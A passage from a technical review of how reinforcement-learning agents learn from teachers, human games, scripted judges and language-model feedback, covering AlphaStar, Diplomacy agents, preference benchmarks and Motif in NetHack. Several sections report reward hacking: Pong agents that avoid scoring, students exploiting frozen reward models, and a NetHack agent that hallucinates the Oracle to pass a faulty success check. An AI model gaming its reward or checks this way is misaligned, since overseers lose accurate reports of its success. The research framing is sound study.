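| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
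| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

With a constant weight λ, the student learned quickly but stopped improving just above its teacher's score. A poorly chosen schedule for λ eliminated the long-term gain. To avoid guessing a schedule, Schmitt and colleagues trained several students in parallel and regularly replaced weaker ones with slightly altered copies of stronger ones, including their values of λ.

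With a single teacher, students with automatic adjustment reached a score of 30 with 6.9 times less experience than students without a teacher, but a score of 50 with only 1.5 times less. With a specialist teacher for each task, they reached 50 with 9.6 times less and finished at 73.8. These figures exclude the teachers' own training. The single teacher trained on 10 billion frames, while its student saved about 2.8 billion in reaching 50, so kickstarting is useful mainly when the teacher already exists.

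The automatic weights also helped when a teacher was bad. In a game of laser tag against one opponent, the specialist teacher had learned nothing because it rarely met the opponent. The weight on its advice soon fell to zero, and the student succeeded by using skills from another specialist, which had trained against three opponents.

### What human replays added in StarCraft II

Self-play can teach a strategy only if the agents come across it. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and a game takes thousands of steps. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft useful.

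*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presented AlphaStar, which used human games to get past this problem. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 replays. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, much as in kickstarting, and in some games a bonus for following the order of construction from a human game. It played against past and present versions of itself and against agents that specialised in finding weaknesses.

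The researchers removed these uses of human data in a simplified version of the experiment.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing has a rating of 0, and the game's own "very easy" opponent has 418. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the rating by only 84 points without the penalty, but by 464 with it, so human data not only gave the agents a good start but also kept them exploring sensible strategies. The test covered one map and one match-up with limited training, so it doesn't prove that self-play from scratch would always fail.

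The full AlphaStar system ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the policy trained to imitate human replays ranked above 84%. The rules already defined winning, so the replays were useful for teaching skill rather than for specifying the goal. AlphaStar also had no human partner, so it did not need to share a partner's habits.

### Diplomacy without human data

An agent's success can depend on its partner even in a very simple game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two players who must pick the same card out of five without communicating. Two agents that train together can settle on any card as a convention and always succeed. But if separate pairs settle on their cards at random, an agent that switches partners will match only one time in five.

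Diplomacy often requires players to coordinate their choices. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls a majority wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them together. All units are equally strong, so attackers need support, which may come from another player's units. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that nobody can win without help. Researchers mostly studied the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk. Two allies must then guess which of them will attack and which will support. Either arrangement works, but the attack fails if their orders don't match.

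*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, so DORA searched one turn ahead over a small set of candidate actions and looked for better candidates by changing orders in one area of the map. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. The huge number of actions therefore did not by itself make human examples necessary.

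In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. Equally strong players would each score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
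| Self-play agent that began from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored low against SearchBot, but SearchBot scored far lower among copies of DORA, so a general lack of skill can't explain DORA's result. Two DORA agents trained from different random starts also did badly when one played among copies of the other, although they had learned in the same way. Each had probably settled on its own conventions.

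The rules of Diplomacy define winning as precisely as those of Go, so agents can become skilled by playing one another. But they can't learn this way which of several workable conventions people use. More self-play would not solve this, since an agent can keep getting better at cooperating with its own copies without learning people's conventions.

### Combining self-play with human conventions

Starting from human games helps, but self-play may then move the agent away from how people play. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games and then by self-play. According to a later review by Bakhtin's team, self-play made this agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

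Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the human policy in place throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, subtracts a penalty from an action's expected score as its policy departs from an imitation of human play. After enough planning, its probability of choosing an action is proportional to

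human probability × exp(expected score / λ)

Suppose people choose one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the rarer action has an expected score 0.05 higher. The agent picks the rarer action 29% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 97% of the time with λ = 0.01. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values, some of which produce moves close to ordinary human play and some of which produce more calculating ones. It mostly uses a very low λ for its own moves, so it can exploit good opportunities while still predicting human-like play from others.

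The researchers tested their agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six humans from a pool of 62. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13%, about what an average player would score. The fourth agent, which had learned only to respond well to imitated human play, averaged 23%. With 50 games per agent, the gap between it and Diplodocus could be chance, but the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is too large to be.

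Conventions matter even more when players can talk, since an agent trained only with copies of itself would have no reason to use English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning and reached human level in the full game, including negotiation.

### Getting conventions from less human data

Recent work has reduced the amount of human data needed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. This reward does not specify which side of the road to use or when to give way. They added a penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, alongside roughly 60 years of simulated practice.

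In tests among vehicles that replayed recorded human routes, adding a small amount of human data to self-play reduced the share of drives in which the agent caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation system that had learned from 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6%. However, the agent left the road in 1.4% of drives with the human data, compared with 0.6% with self-play alone. Recorded drivers also can't react to the agent, so the test only approximates driving among people.

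Other researchers try to avoid relying on human data by training agents in more varied situations. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents in virtual versions of a task with some states blocked, and reported strong results with human partners.

Language models are another source of conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues asked language models to write game-playing programs that would cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The models could test their programs only in self-play before revising them. The table shows average scores in three kitchens from Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, first for a program paired with a copy of itself and then for one paired with a program from a separate run of the same method.

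| Method | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-time Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Other-Play, designed for new partners | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

The programs' performance dropped very little with a new partner, and programs from different companies' models also worked together. This weakens the argument that every new game needs its own human examples. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens tested, so it probably had not memorised solutions to them, though it may have drawn on broader knowledge of how people divide up work. Programs from separate runs may cooperate with each other but not with people.

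Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, is a closer test. People often agree beforehand on what hints mean, and Chirra and colleagues gave the language models a written description of one such set of conventions. The resulting programs played better than earlier methods with a bot that follows these conventions, but they played worse with copies of themselves than the strongest self-play agents did. The researchers then used a program as an adviser, pushing students towards its actions during self-play. These students played nearly as well with copies of themselves as the strongest agents did, and they did best both with that bot and with bots trained on human games.

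## Preferences from scripted judges and models of the human

Self-play needs no judge because the rules of the game determine the winner. Without such rules, a student can learn from a judge's preferences between pairs of clips. Most researchers who test these methods use a scripted judge, a program that adds up the rewards in each clip under a known reward function and prefers the clip with the higher total.

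A scripted judge replaces humans only in labelling. Someone must already have written the reward function it uses, so it can't define a new task. Tu, Sun and colleagues argued in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* that relying on such a reward undermines the original purpose of learning from preferences.

Saving human labour is still worthwhile in research. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 human labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. At that rate, comparing five methods on one game, with ten runs of each, would take 250 hours of labelling. A scripted judge answers instantly, and researchers can check the student against the same reward that the judge uses.

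### People and scripts compared in 2017

In Christiano and colleagues' method, the student trains on the reward model's output while the judge is still labelling. A program repeatedly picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the student's latest behaviour, and the reward model changes as the labels arrive. The reward model averages three networks, and the program picks the pairs on which they disagree most. It sends pairs to the judge less often as training goes on.

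On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones. With 700 scripted labels, students nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as scripted ones on every task except Ant, which uses a four-legged robot. There, human labels worked significantly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The researchers had removed a penalty for large motor forces from the rewards because people can't see these forces in a clip, which probably made the human and scripted judgments more similar.

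On seven Atari games, people gave 5,500 labels. In most games, these labels trained the student as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Human labels worked better than scripted ones in Enduro, where people rewarded progress that the score ignores. They worked worse in Q\*bert, where the student never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run.

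### Adding demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to imitate an expert's recorded games before the agents learned from preferences. The full schedule had 6,800 preference labels, which a scripted judge supplied in most experiments.

Some runs also used 1,000 automatic labels, each ranking a clip from the expert's games above a clip from the student's early play. This scripted judge needs no reward function, but it depends on the expert playing well. In Breakout, where the expert played poorly, the labels hurt performance.

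The table shows average scores. The students with a learned reward had scripted and automatic labels. The last column comes from separate runs without automatic labels.

| Game | Expert | Student, learned reward | Student, true reward | Human labels against scripted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | better |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | worse |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | similar |
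| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | worse |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | worse |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | similar |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | similar |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | similar |

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, students made no progress from preferences alone. In Q\*bert, students with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than students with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

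Human labels did worse in three games partly because people judged clips by something other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, even though dying costs no points, and the student became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the student sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

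Ibarz and colleagues measured success by the game score, which favours the scripted judge because its preferences are based on that score. A person who wants a careful player in Montezuma's Revenge and gets one has arguably taught well, whatever the score. But nobody wants a Pong player that misses the ball on purpose, so in that game the human labels also failed by people's own standards.

People also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. Adding errors at this rate to the scripted labels hardly affected scores in most games, but lowered them substantially in Montezuma's Revenge.

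### Scripted judges with human failings

A method that works with perfect labels may not work with people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with a perfect scripted judge and five imperfect ones. The judges choose between clips using the Bradley-Terry formula, with β × V in place of each clip's total reward. V is the sum of the clip's rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every later step in the clip. If γ is below 1, later steps count more. A very high β makes the judge always pick the clip with the higher V, and β = 0 makes it choose at random.

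In an invented example, clip A has rewards of 3, 1 and 1, and clip B has rewards of 1, 1 and 2.8. The plain totals are 5 and 4.8.

| Judge | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher total | A |
| Noisy | Uses the formula with β = 1 | A, with a probability of 55% |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its labels | A, with a probability of 90% |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9 | B, by 4.51 to 4.33 |
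| Calls ties | Calls a tie if the totals are within a threshold, here 0.5 | Tie |
| Skips | Discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold, here 6 | None |

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE has the student explore widely before the judge compares any clips, so that the first clips differ enough to be worth comparing. PEBBLE did better in most tasks.

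Both methods often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken judges, which give wrong labels. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, students learned more from the judges that called ties or skipped pairs than from the perfect one. Forcing a judge to choose between two nearly equal clips may therefore be worse than letting it call a tie or skip the pair.

Researchers still use scripted judges. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds the simulated errors from B-Pref to its scripted labels, which changes 16% of the labels in one setting and 28% in another.

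All six judges still base their choices on the same reward function, whereas people may not. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers each clip's total reward as a guide for close cases. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

People's choices can also depend on what they think the student can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that showing people a single video beforehand significantly shifted their preferences.

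Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, question whether people add up rewards. People may instead judge how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. In Mountain Car, the car loses one point per step until it reaches the top, so a scripted judge would score most clips of equal length as ties. A person might notice that one of the cars is building up speed and prefer that clip.

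### How well scripted judges predict results with people

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each student received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000. The table gives the students' reward as a fraction of that earned by students trained on the true reward.

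| Task | People, up to the last round | Script, up to the last round | People, afterwards | Script, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The scripted judge was a good predictor of how well people's students did while labels were still arriving, but it overestimated how well they did later. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide a student whose behaviour is already close to the target.

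In the first round, both kinds of judge labelled the same clips, and students did better with the human labels on all three tasks. For walking, students reached 0.87 with human labels and 0.69 with scripted ones. The labels matched on only 58% to 75% of pairs, depending on the task. People often called the robot's early, nearly random movements a tie, while the script never did. This fits Lee and colleagues' result with the four-legged robot.

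For standing and walking, training only on the pairs on which people agreed most gave worse results than training on a random selection. Agreement among people is therefore a poor way to pick useful labels.

The experiment used a single learning method, so it doesn't show whether the method that works best with a scripted judge also works best with people. Also, a majority vote of fifty people is probably much more consistent than one contractor's answers.

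*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared scripted and human labels for students that learn from fixed recordings. Across seven datasets, the average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. The whole difference comes from two datasets of a walking robot.

Scripted judges can also choose between clips that people find hard to rank. Tu and colleagues describe two clips of a robot arm that fails to press a button. In one, the arm drifts upwards, and in the other, it moves back and to the left. A person would struggle to say which is closer to success, but a script can choose by comparing the clips' total rewards.

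### Models that take over from the judge

When no reward function is available, researchers can collect some labels from a person and train a model to supply the rest. Using the reward model itself to label new pairs of clips adds little, because the labels come from its own predictions of the person's choices. Suppose it predicts a 75% chance that the person prefers clip A. Training it on 75% as the label changes nothing, since the prediction already matches the label. Rounding the label up to "A" only pushes the prediction further toward A.

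*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) states that a model trained on all of its own labels will perform no better than before, so its method keeps only the labels the model is confident in. *SURF* (2022) uses the same kind of filter. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried a related technique on Atari and found little improvement and less stable training.

Zhan, Tao and Cao (2020), in *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning*, trained a separate network to imitate the judge. They called the approach GAN-assisted, after generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their judge model, which resembles the second network, has two hidden layers of 64 units. It takes one clip at a time and estimates the probability that a person would choose it.

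Because the network scores each clip separately, the two probabilities for a pair need not add up to 1. If it gives clip A 0.9 and clip B 0.8, the training formula effectively turns this into a 55% preference for A. Scoring the clips separately is a weakness because a person's choice depends on both clips, so the same clip can win against a bad alternative and lose against a good one.

The table shows the final reward on four simulated robots. The first column shows how many labels each judge gave at the start, and every judge gave more during training.

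| Source of labels | Swimmer | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true reward) | 88 | 3,322 | 1,882 | 8 |
| Scripted judge, 175 | 140 | 4,063 | 5,514 | 617 |
| People, 345 | 140 | 2,758 | 2,712 | 292 |
| Judge model, 175 | 131 | 4,124 | 8,238 | 878 |

Zhan and colleagues claimed that the method saves about 99.8% of human time, or 84% compared with Christiano and colleagues' method. They estimated both figures by assuming that a label takes five seconds, rather than measuring them. They put the human time at 0.08 to 0.83 hours, or roughly 60 to 600 labels, but didn't say how many labels they used to train the judge model.

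The 84% comes from comparing with a range of 0.5 to 5 hours, which includes Christiano and colleagues' Atari games. Their robot tasks needed only 700 labels, or 58 minutes at five seconds each. If the judge model needed the full 0.83 hours (50 minutes), it would save about 15% of that time.

The human judge was apparently a real person. Oddly, though, students on three of the four robots learned far more from the imitation than from people. The imitation may have removed some human errors. But Zhan and colleagues checked its accuracy against a scripted judge, so there is little evidence that it had learned what the people wanted.

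Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted labels to express how strongly the judge prefers a clip. Their labels run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie. If the left clip is better, the label is

0.5 + 0.5 × (left clip's reward − low) / (high − low)

where "low" and "high" are the values that cut off the bottom and top tenth of all rewards, and the fraction stays between 0 and 1. The right clip's reward does not appear in the formula. Suppose low is 0 and high is 100. A clip with a reward of 90 beats one with 89 by a label of 0.95, while a clip with 20 beats one with 0 by only 0.60. The label therefore measures how good the winner is, and says little about how much better it is than the loser.

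A simple regression model, either linear or support vector, then learned to predict these labels. In each experiment, the judge provided 980 of the 1,400 labels and the model provided the other 420 (30%). On four of the five simulated robots, all except Cheetah, students did at least as well as they did with 1,400 judge labels.

When the model supplied half of the labels, students did only about as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning without preferences. Students with 700 judge labels and no model generally did better than that, so the model's labels probably did harm. Cao and colleagues did not test 980 judge labels alone, which might have worked as well as 980 plus 420 predicted ones.

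The "human" in these experiments was a scripted judge that always preferred the option with the higher reward, so the 420 labels the method saved would have taken no human time. Cao and colleagues estimated that the method would save a real person seven minutes per experiment, at one second per label.

### Judging what the judge never saw

A model of a judge can correctly score clips the judge never saw, and learning from preferences depends on this. In the 2017 experiments, the reward model scored almost all of the students' behaviour without labels, and its scores were good enough for most tasks. But the student's behaviour keeps changing, and training pushes it toward whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour the model scores highly by mistake.

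Suppose a person wants a robot to walk. Early in training, every clip shows it stumbling slowly, and the person always picks the faster of two clips. Someone who wanted the robot to run would give exactly the same labels. A model trained on these labels may well learn that faster is always better and later prefer a sprint to a walk. Neither more labels of this kind nor a larger network would help, because the labels fit both goals equally well. The person could show which goal they have by comparing one clip of walking with one of sprinting.

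Keeping only confident labels would not catch this error. If the model's predicted total for the sprint is 4 points higher, it gives the sprint a 98% chance of being preferred, so the wrong label would pass most filters. Something similar may have happened in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, where the student that was learning to walk from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, though the experiment does not show why.

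Other experiments trained students without new labels from the judge. Christiano and colleagues trained some Pong students with labels collected only at the start. These students sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new students. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new students did much worse than the original ones. Their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed. Such exploits did not last when the judge kept answering, because it marked them down in new labels.

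*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) analyses a related setting in which a person steps in to correct the student. It proves an upper bound on how far the student can fall short of the person. The bound depends on three errors: a mismatch between the labelled states and the states the student visits, which even perfect labels do not reduce; wrong labels; and imperfect training.

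A model of the judge is more likely to succeed if it also has knowledge from another source. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few human labels for pairs of texts. The classifier uses the internal activity of a language model, which has already learned a great deal from human writing, to label the remaining pairs. Four people then compared the resulting language models with ones trained on 50,000 original labels. They preferred the models trained on the classifier's labels when one training method was used, but preferred those trained on the original labels when the method was more sensitive to wrong labels. Even with the more sensitive method, the classifier's labels worked clearly better than random ones.

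## Preferences from language and vision models

A pretrained language model can judge an agent's behaviour from just a description of the task, without the written reward function that a scripted judge needs, because it has learned from human writing what people usually count as progress. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to open a locked door. When the agent first finds a key, nothing in its experience suggests that the key is useful. A language model can favour picking up the key from the start because the internet contains plenty of text about keys and doors.

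Researchers call preference labels or scores from language models AI feedback. Some of these models, called vision-language models, accept images as well as text. In principle, a vision-language model could have made the Enduro comparisons that Christiano and colleagues made by hand, because the goal of keeping level with other cars can be stated in one sentence. Its accuracy would depend on what it could detect in the clips and how it interpreted the sentence.

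### Judging NetHack by its messages

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game generates a new dungeon every time. On 10% to 20% of screens, it also displays a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues' method, Motif, has a judge compare these messages instead of clips:

1. The researchers collected about ten million screens from agents that were learning to maximise the game score.
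2. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens and gave the two messages in each pair to Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.
3. They trained a reward model on the resulting preference labels.
4. New students then trained on the reward model's output, with or without the game's own reward.

The prompt gave Llama 2 the role of judging good play and progress. Llama 2 was instructed to state what it knew about NetHack, including the goal of the game, and to prefer agents that raise their score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. It then had to analyse both messages and choose the first, the second or neither. About 90% of queries produced a label.

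In one published answer, Llama 2 chose a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet over one about solid stone. The label was sensible, but the stated reason, that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, was wrong because a staircase up leads the other way.

The reward model reads only the message and trains with the Bradley-Terry formula, counting "neither" as a tie. Klissarov and colleagues rescaled its output, r, to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then adjusted it:

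reward = r / N³ if r is at least the median, and 0 otherwise

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message with r = 1.6 earns 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third. Without this division, students got stuck endlessly trying to use armour and weapons, which their limited set of actions did not allow.

Thresholding at the median removes some of the noise from wrong labels, but it also discards information. For example, one of the lowest-ranked messages reports that the player has kicked the pet kitten, but its reward is zero, so the student has no reason to avoid doing this.

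### Results with and without the game's reward

The student's total reward was a weighted sum:

total = 0.1 × judge's reward + w × game's reward

The weight w was 0.1 when the task was to maximise the score, and 10 for tasks where the game gives a single reward of 50 for reaching a certain place. Setting w to 0 left only the judge's reward.

Students trained only on the judge's reward reached a higher game score than students trained only on the score. Students trained on both scored higher still, although the advantage shrank as the weight on the score increased. The paper presents these results as learning curves averaged over ten runs.

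When the task was to reach the third or fourth level of the dungeon, students with only the game's reward never succeeded. Adding a bonus for novelty, based on the same kind of random networks that İlhan and colleagues used for advice, did not help. Motif students made significant progress without the game's reward and even more progress with it. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif students learned faster, but students with the novelty bonus had better final results.

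Students trained on the score rushed downwards and met monsters they were too weak to fight, while those trained on the judge's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The score also gives players a reason to kill their own pet, because they earn nothing for the monsters it kills. Students trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for students trained on the judge's reward, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

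Part of the benefit probably came from the timing of the rewards. Llama 2 favoured messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which usually lead to better outcomes later. The student therefore received a reward immediately and did not have to work out which early action had led to a better outcome.

Students that didn't use the score beat those trained on it. This is a little less surprising given that the messages came from agents trained for a billion steps to maximise the score, and that the standard prompt named several ways to raise it. When the researchers removed those hints from the prompt, the students still did well, but not as well as before.

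### Changing the prompt

Klissarov and colleagues steered students by adding a preference to the judge's prompt. Compared with having a judge with no hints, a preference for gold led students to collect 106% more of it, and a preference for combat led them to kill 150% more monsters. A preference for going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. As a side effect, the combat prompt made the reward model favour attacks on the pet.

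The hardest task was finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Students with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, even though they almost never left the first level.

The student had found another way to complete the task. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mold, ate the corpse, and then approached another monster without attacking it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the monster sometimes appeared as the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted this as completing the task.

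The error was in the success check rather than the judge's labels. Students trained on the game's reward alone never found the trick. The student learned to survive and fight from the judge's reward, and the game's reward then made it worthwhile to use those skills on the mold. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately produce unwanted behaviour when combined. When they stopped counting hallucinated Oracles as successes, students still found the real one, though less often.

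A slightly different prompt also got rid of the trick. Among other small changes, it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. Students then went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. This difference would be hard to predict from reading the two prompts or from testing them on the score task, where students scored about the same with both.

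### Labelling while the student plays

Before training starts, Motif needs a varied collection of messages from an agent that already plays reasonably well. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement. Its system, ONI, runs the judge on a separate machine while the student plays, so the judge always labels the student's own experience.

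The student takes up to 30,000 steps per second without waiting for the judge's labels. The judge labelled the newest messages first. During 2 billion steps, which took about 20 hours, it labelled roughly 810,000 messages, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning a language model's answers into rewards. In the simplest, the language model marks messages as helpful or unhelpful, and the student receives a reward of 1 whenever a message marked helpful appears again. In the second, these marks are used to train a classifier that can also rate messages the language model has never processed. In the third, the language model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif.

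Over five runs per task, the classifier matched Motif on every task except Oracle, where it still did well. Comparing pairs did not significantly improve on the classifier. Looking up old answers worked nearly as well, probably because the same messages keep appearing early in the game. With only 1% of the labels, lookup did much worse, while the classifier was hardly affected.

A much simpler reward, which scored messages by how closely their words matched a written goal, also came close to Motif and ONI on these tasks, so the tasks may require less judgement than they seem to. Word matching and ONI differed when Zheng and colleagues set two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. The two descriptions share most of their words, and word matching produced nearly identical students, while ONI's students behaved differently for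 each goal.

The quality of the judge also mattered less than in the earlier work, where Motif's students had done better with larger versions of Llama 2. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, a judge with 8 billion parameters did about as well as one with 70 billion.

ONI's results were among the best on these tasks in 2024, but the tasks cover only the very beginning of NetHack, which takes tens to hundreds of thousands of steps to win. The Oracle task also still accepted hallucinated Oracles, so the student could succeed without making the journey.

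### Comparing, scoring and writing code

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways a pretrained model can supply rewards: choosing between two observations, giving each observation a number, writing code that calculates a reward, and measuring how similar an observation is to a written goal. It tests them on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

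Only preferences worked in all four settings. Direct scores were nearly as good on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Code worked well only when it had access to quantities such as an object's position. Similarity gave the worst results overall.

The researchers also had GPT-4o choose actions itself. It matched the students trained on preferences on the web tasks but did worse on the others, even though those preferences came from smaller models. In a separate test, a language model did poorly at picking which of two observations would follow from an action. So in 2024, a model could recognise progress in a game it could not play. The game-playing programs in Chirra and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that newer models are much better at acting.

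### Judging a robot from pictures

Many tasks produce no messages. A folded cloth is also hard to describe in words, and a program that measured the fold would have to track many points on the fabric. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave a vision-language model pairs of images from the student's attempts and a one-sentence description of the goal.

The judge first describes both images and compares how well each achieves the goal. It then receives this analysis in a second query and labels the pair "first image", "second image" or "no difference". Training excludes pairs labelled "no difference". The rest of the method is PEBBLE, with the model in place of the human judge. The method recalculates the rewards of all stored experience each time the reward model changes.

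Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer, folding a cloth and carrying a glass of water without spilling it. They reported much better results than with direct scores from the same kind of model or with measures of similarity between image and text. The method works only if a picture shows how well the student is doing. Each judgement uses a single image, which can't show whether a robot is moving towards a handle or away from it.

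Later work uses these labels differently. The 2025 paper *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* trains the student directly on the preferences. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked the judge to rank three, four or five images at once. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best image, then the best of the rest, and so on.

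Suppose the reward model gives images A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of choosing A first is e² / (e² + e + 1), or 0.67. The probability of then choosing B over C is e / (e + 1), or 0.73. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. A program can also split a ranking of five images into ten pairs and train the reward model on them with the ordinary pairwise formula.

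Katkuri and colleagues compared both approaches on three Meta-World tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts after 100,000 steps, averaged over five runs. The last row shows a reference method that does not rely on the judge.

| Method | Images per ranking | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking | 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
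| Whole ranking | 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Whole ranking | 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
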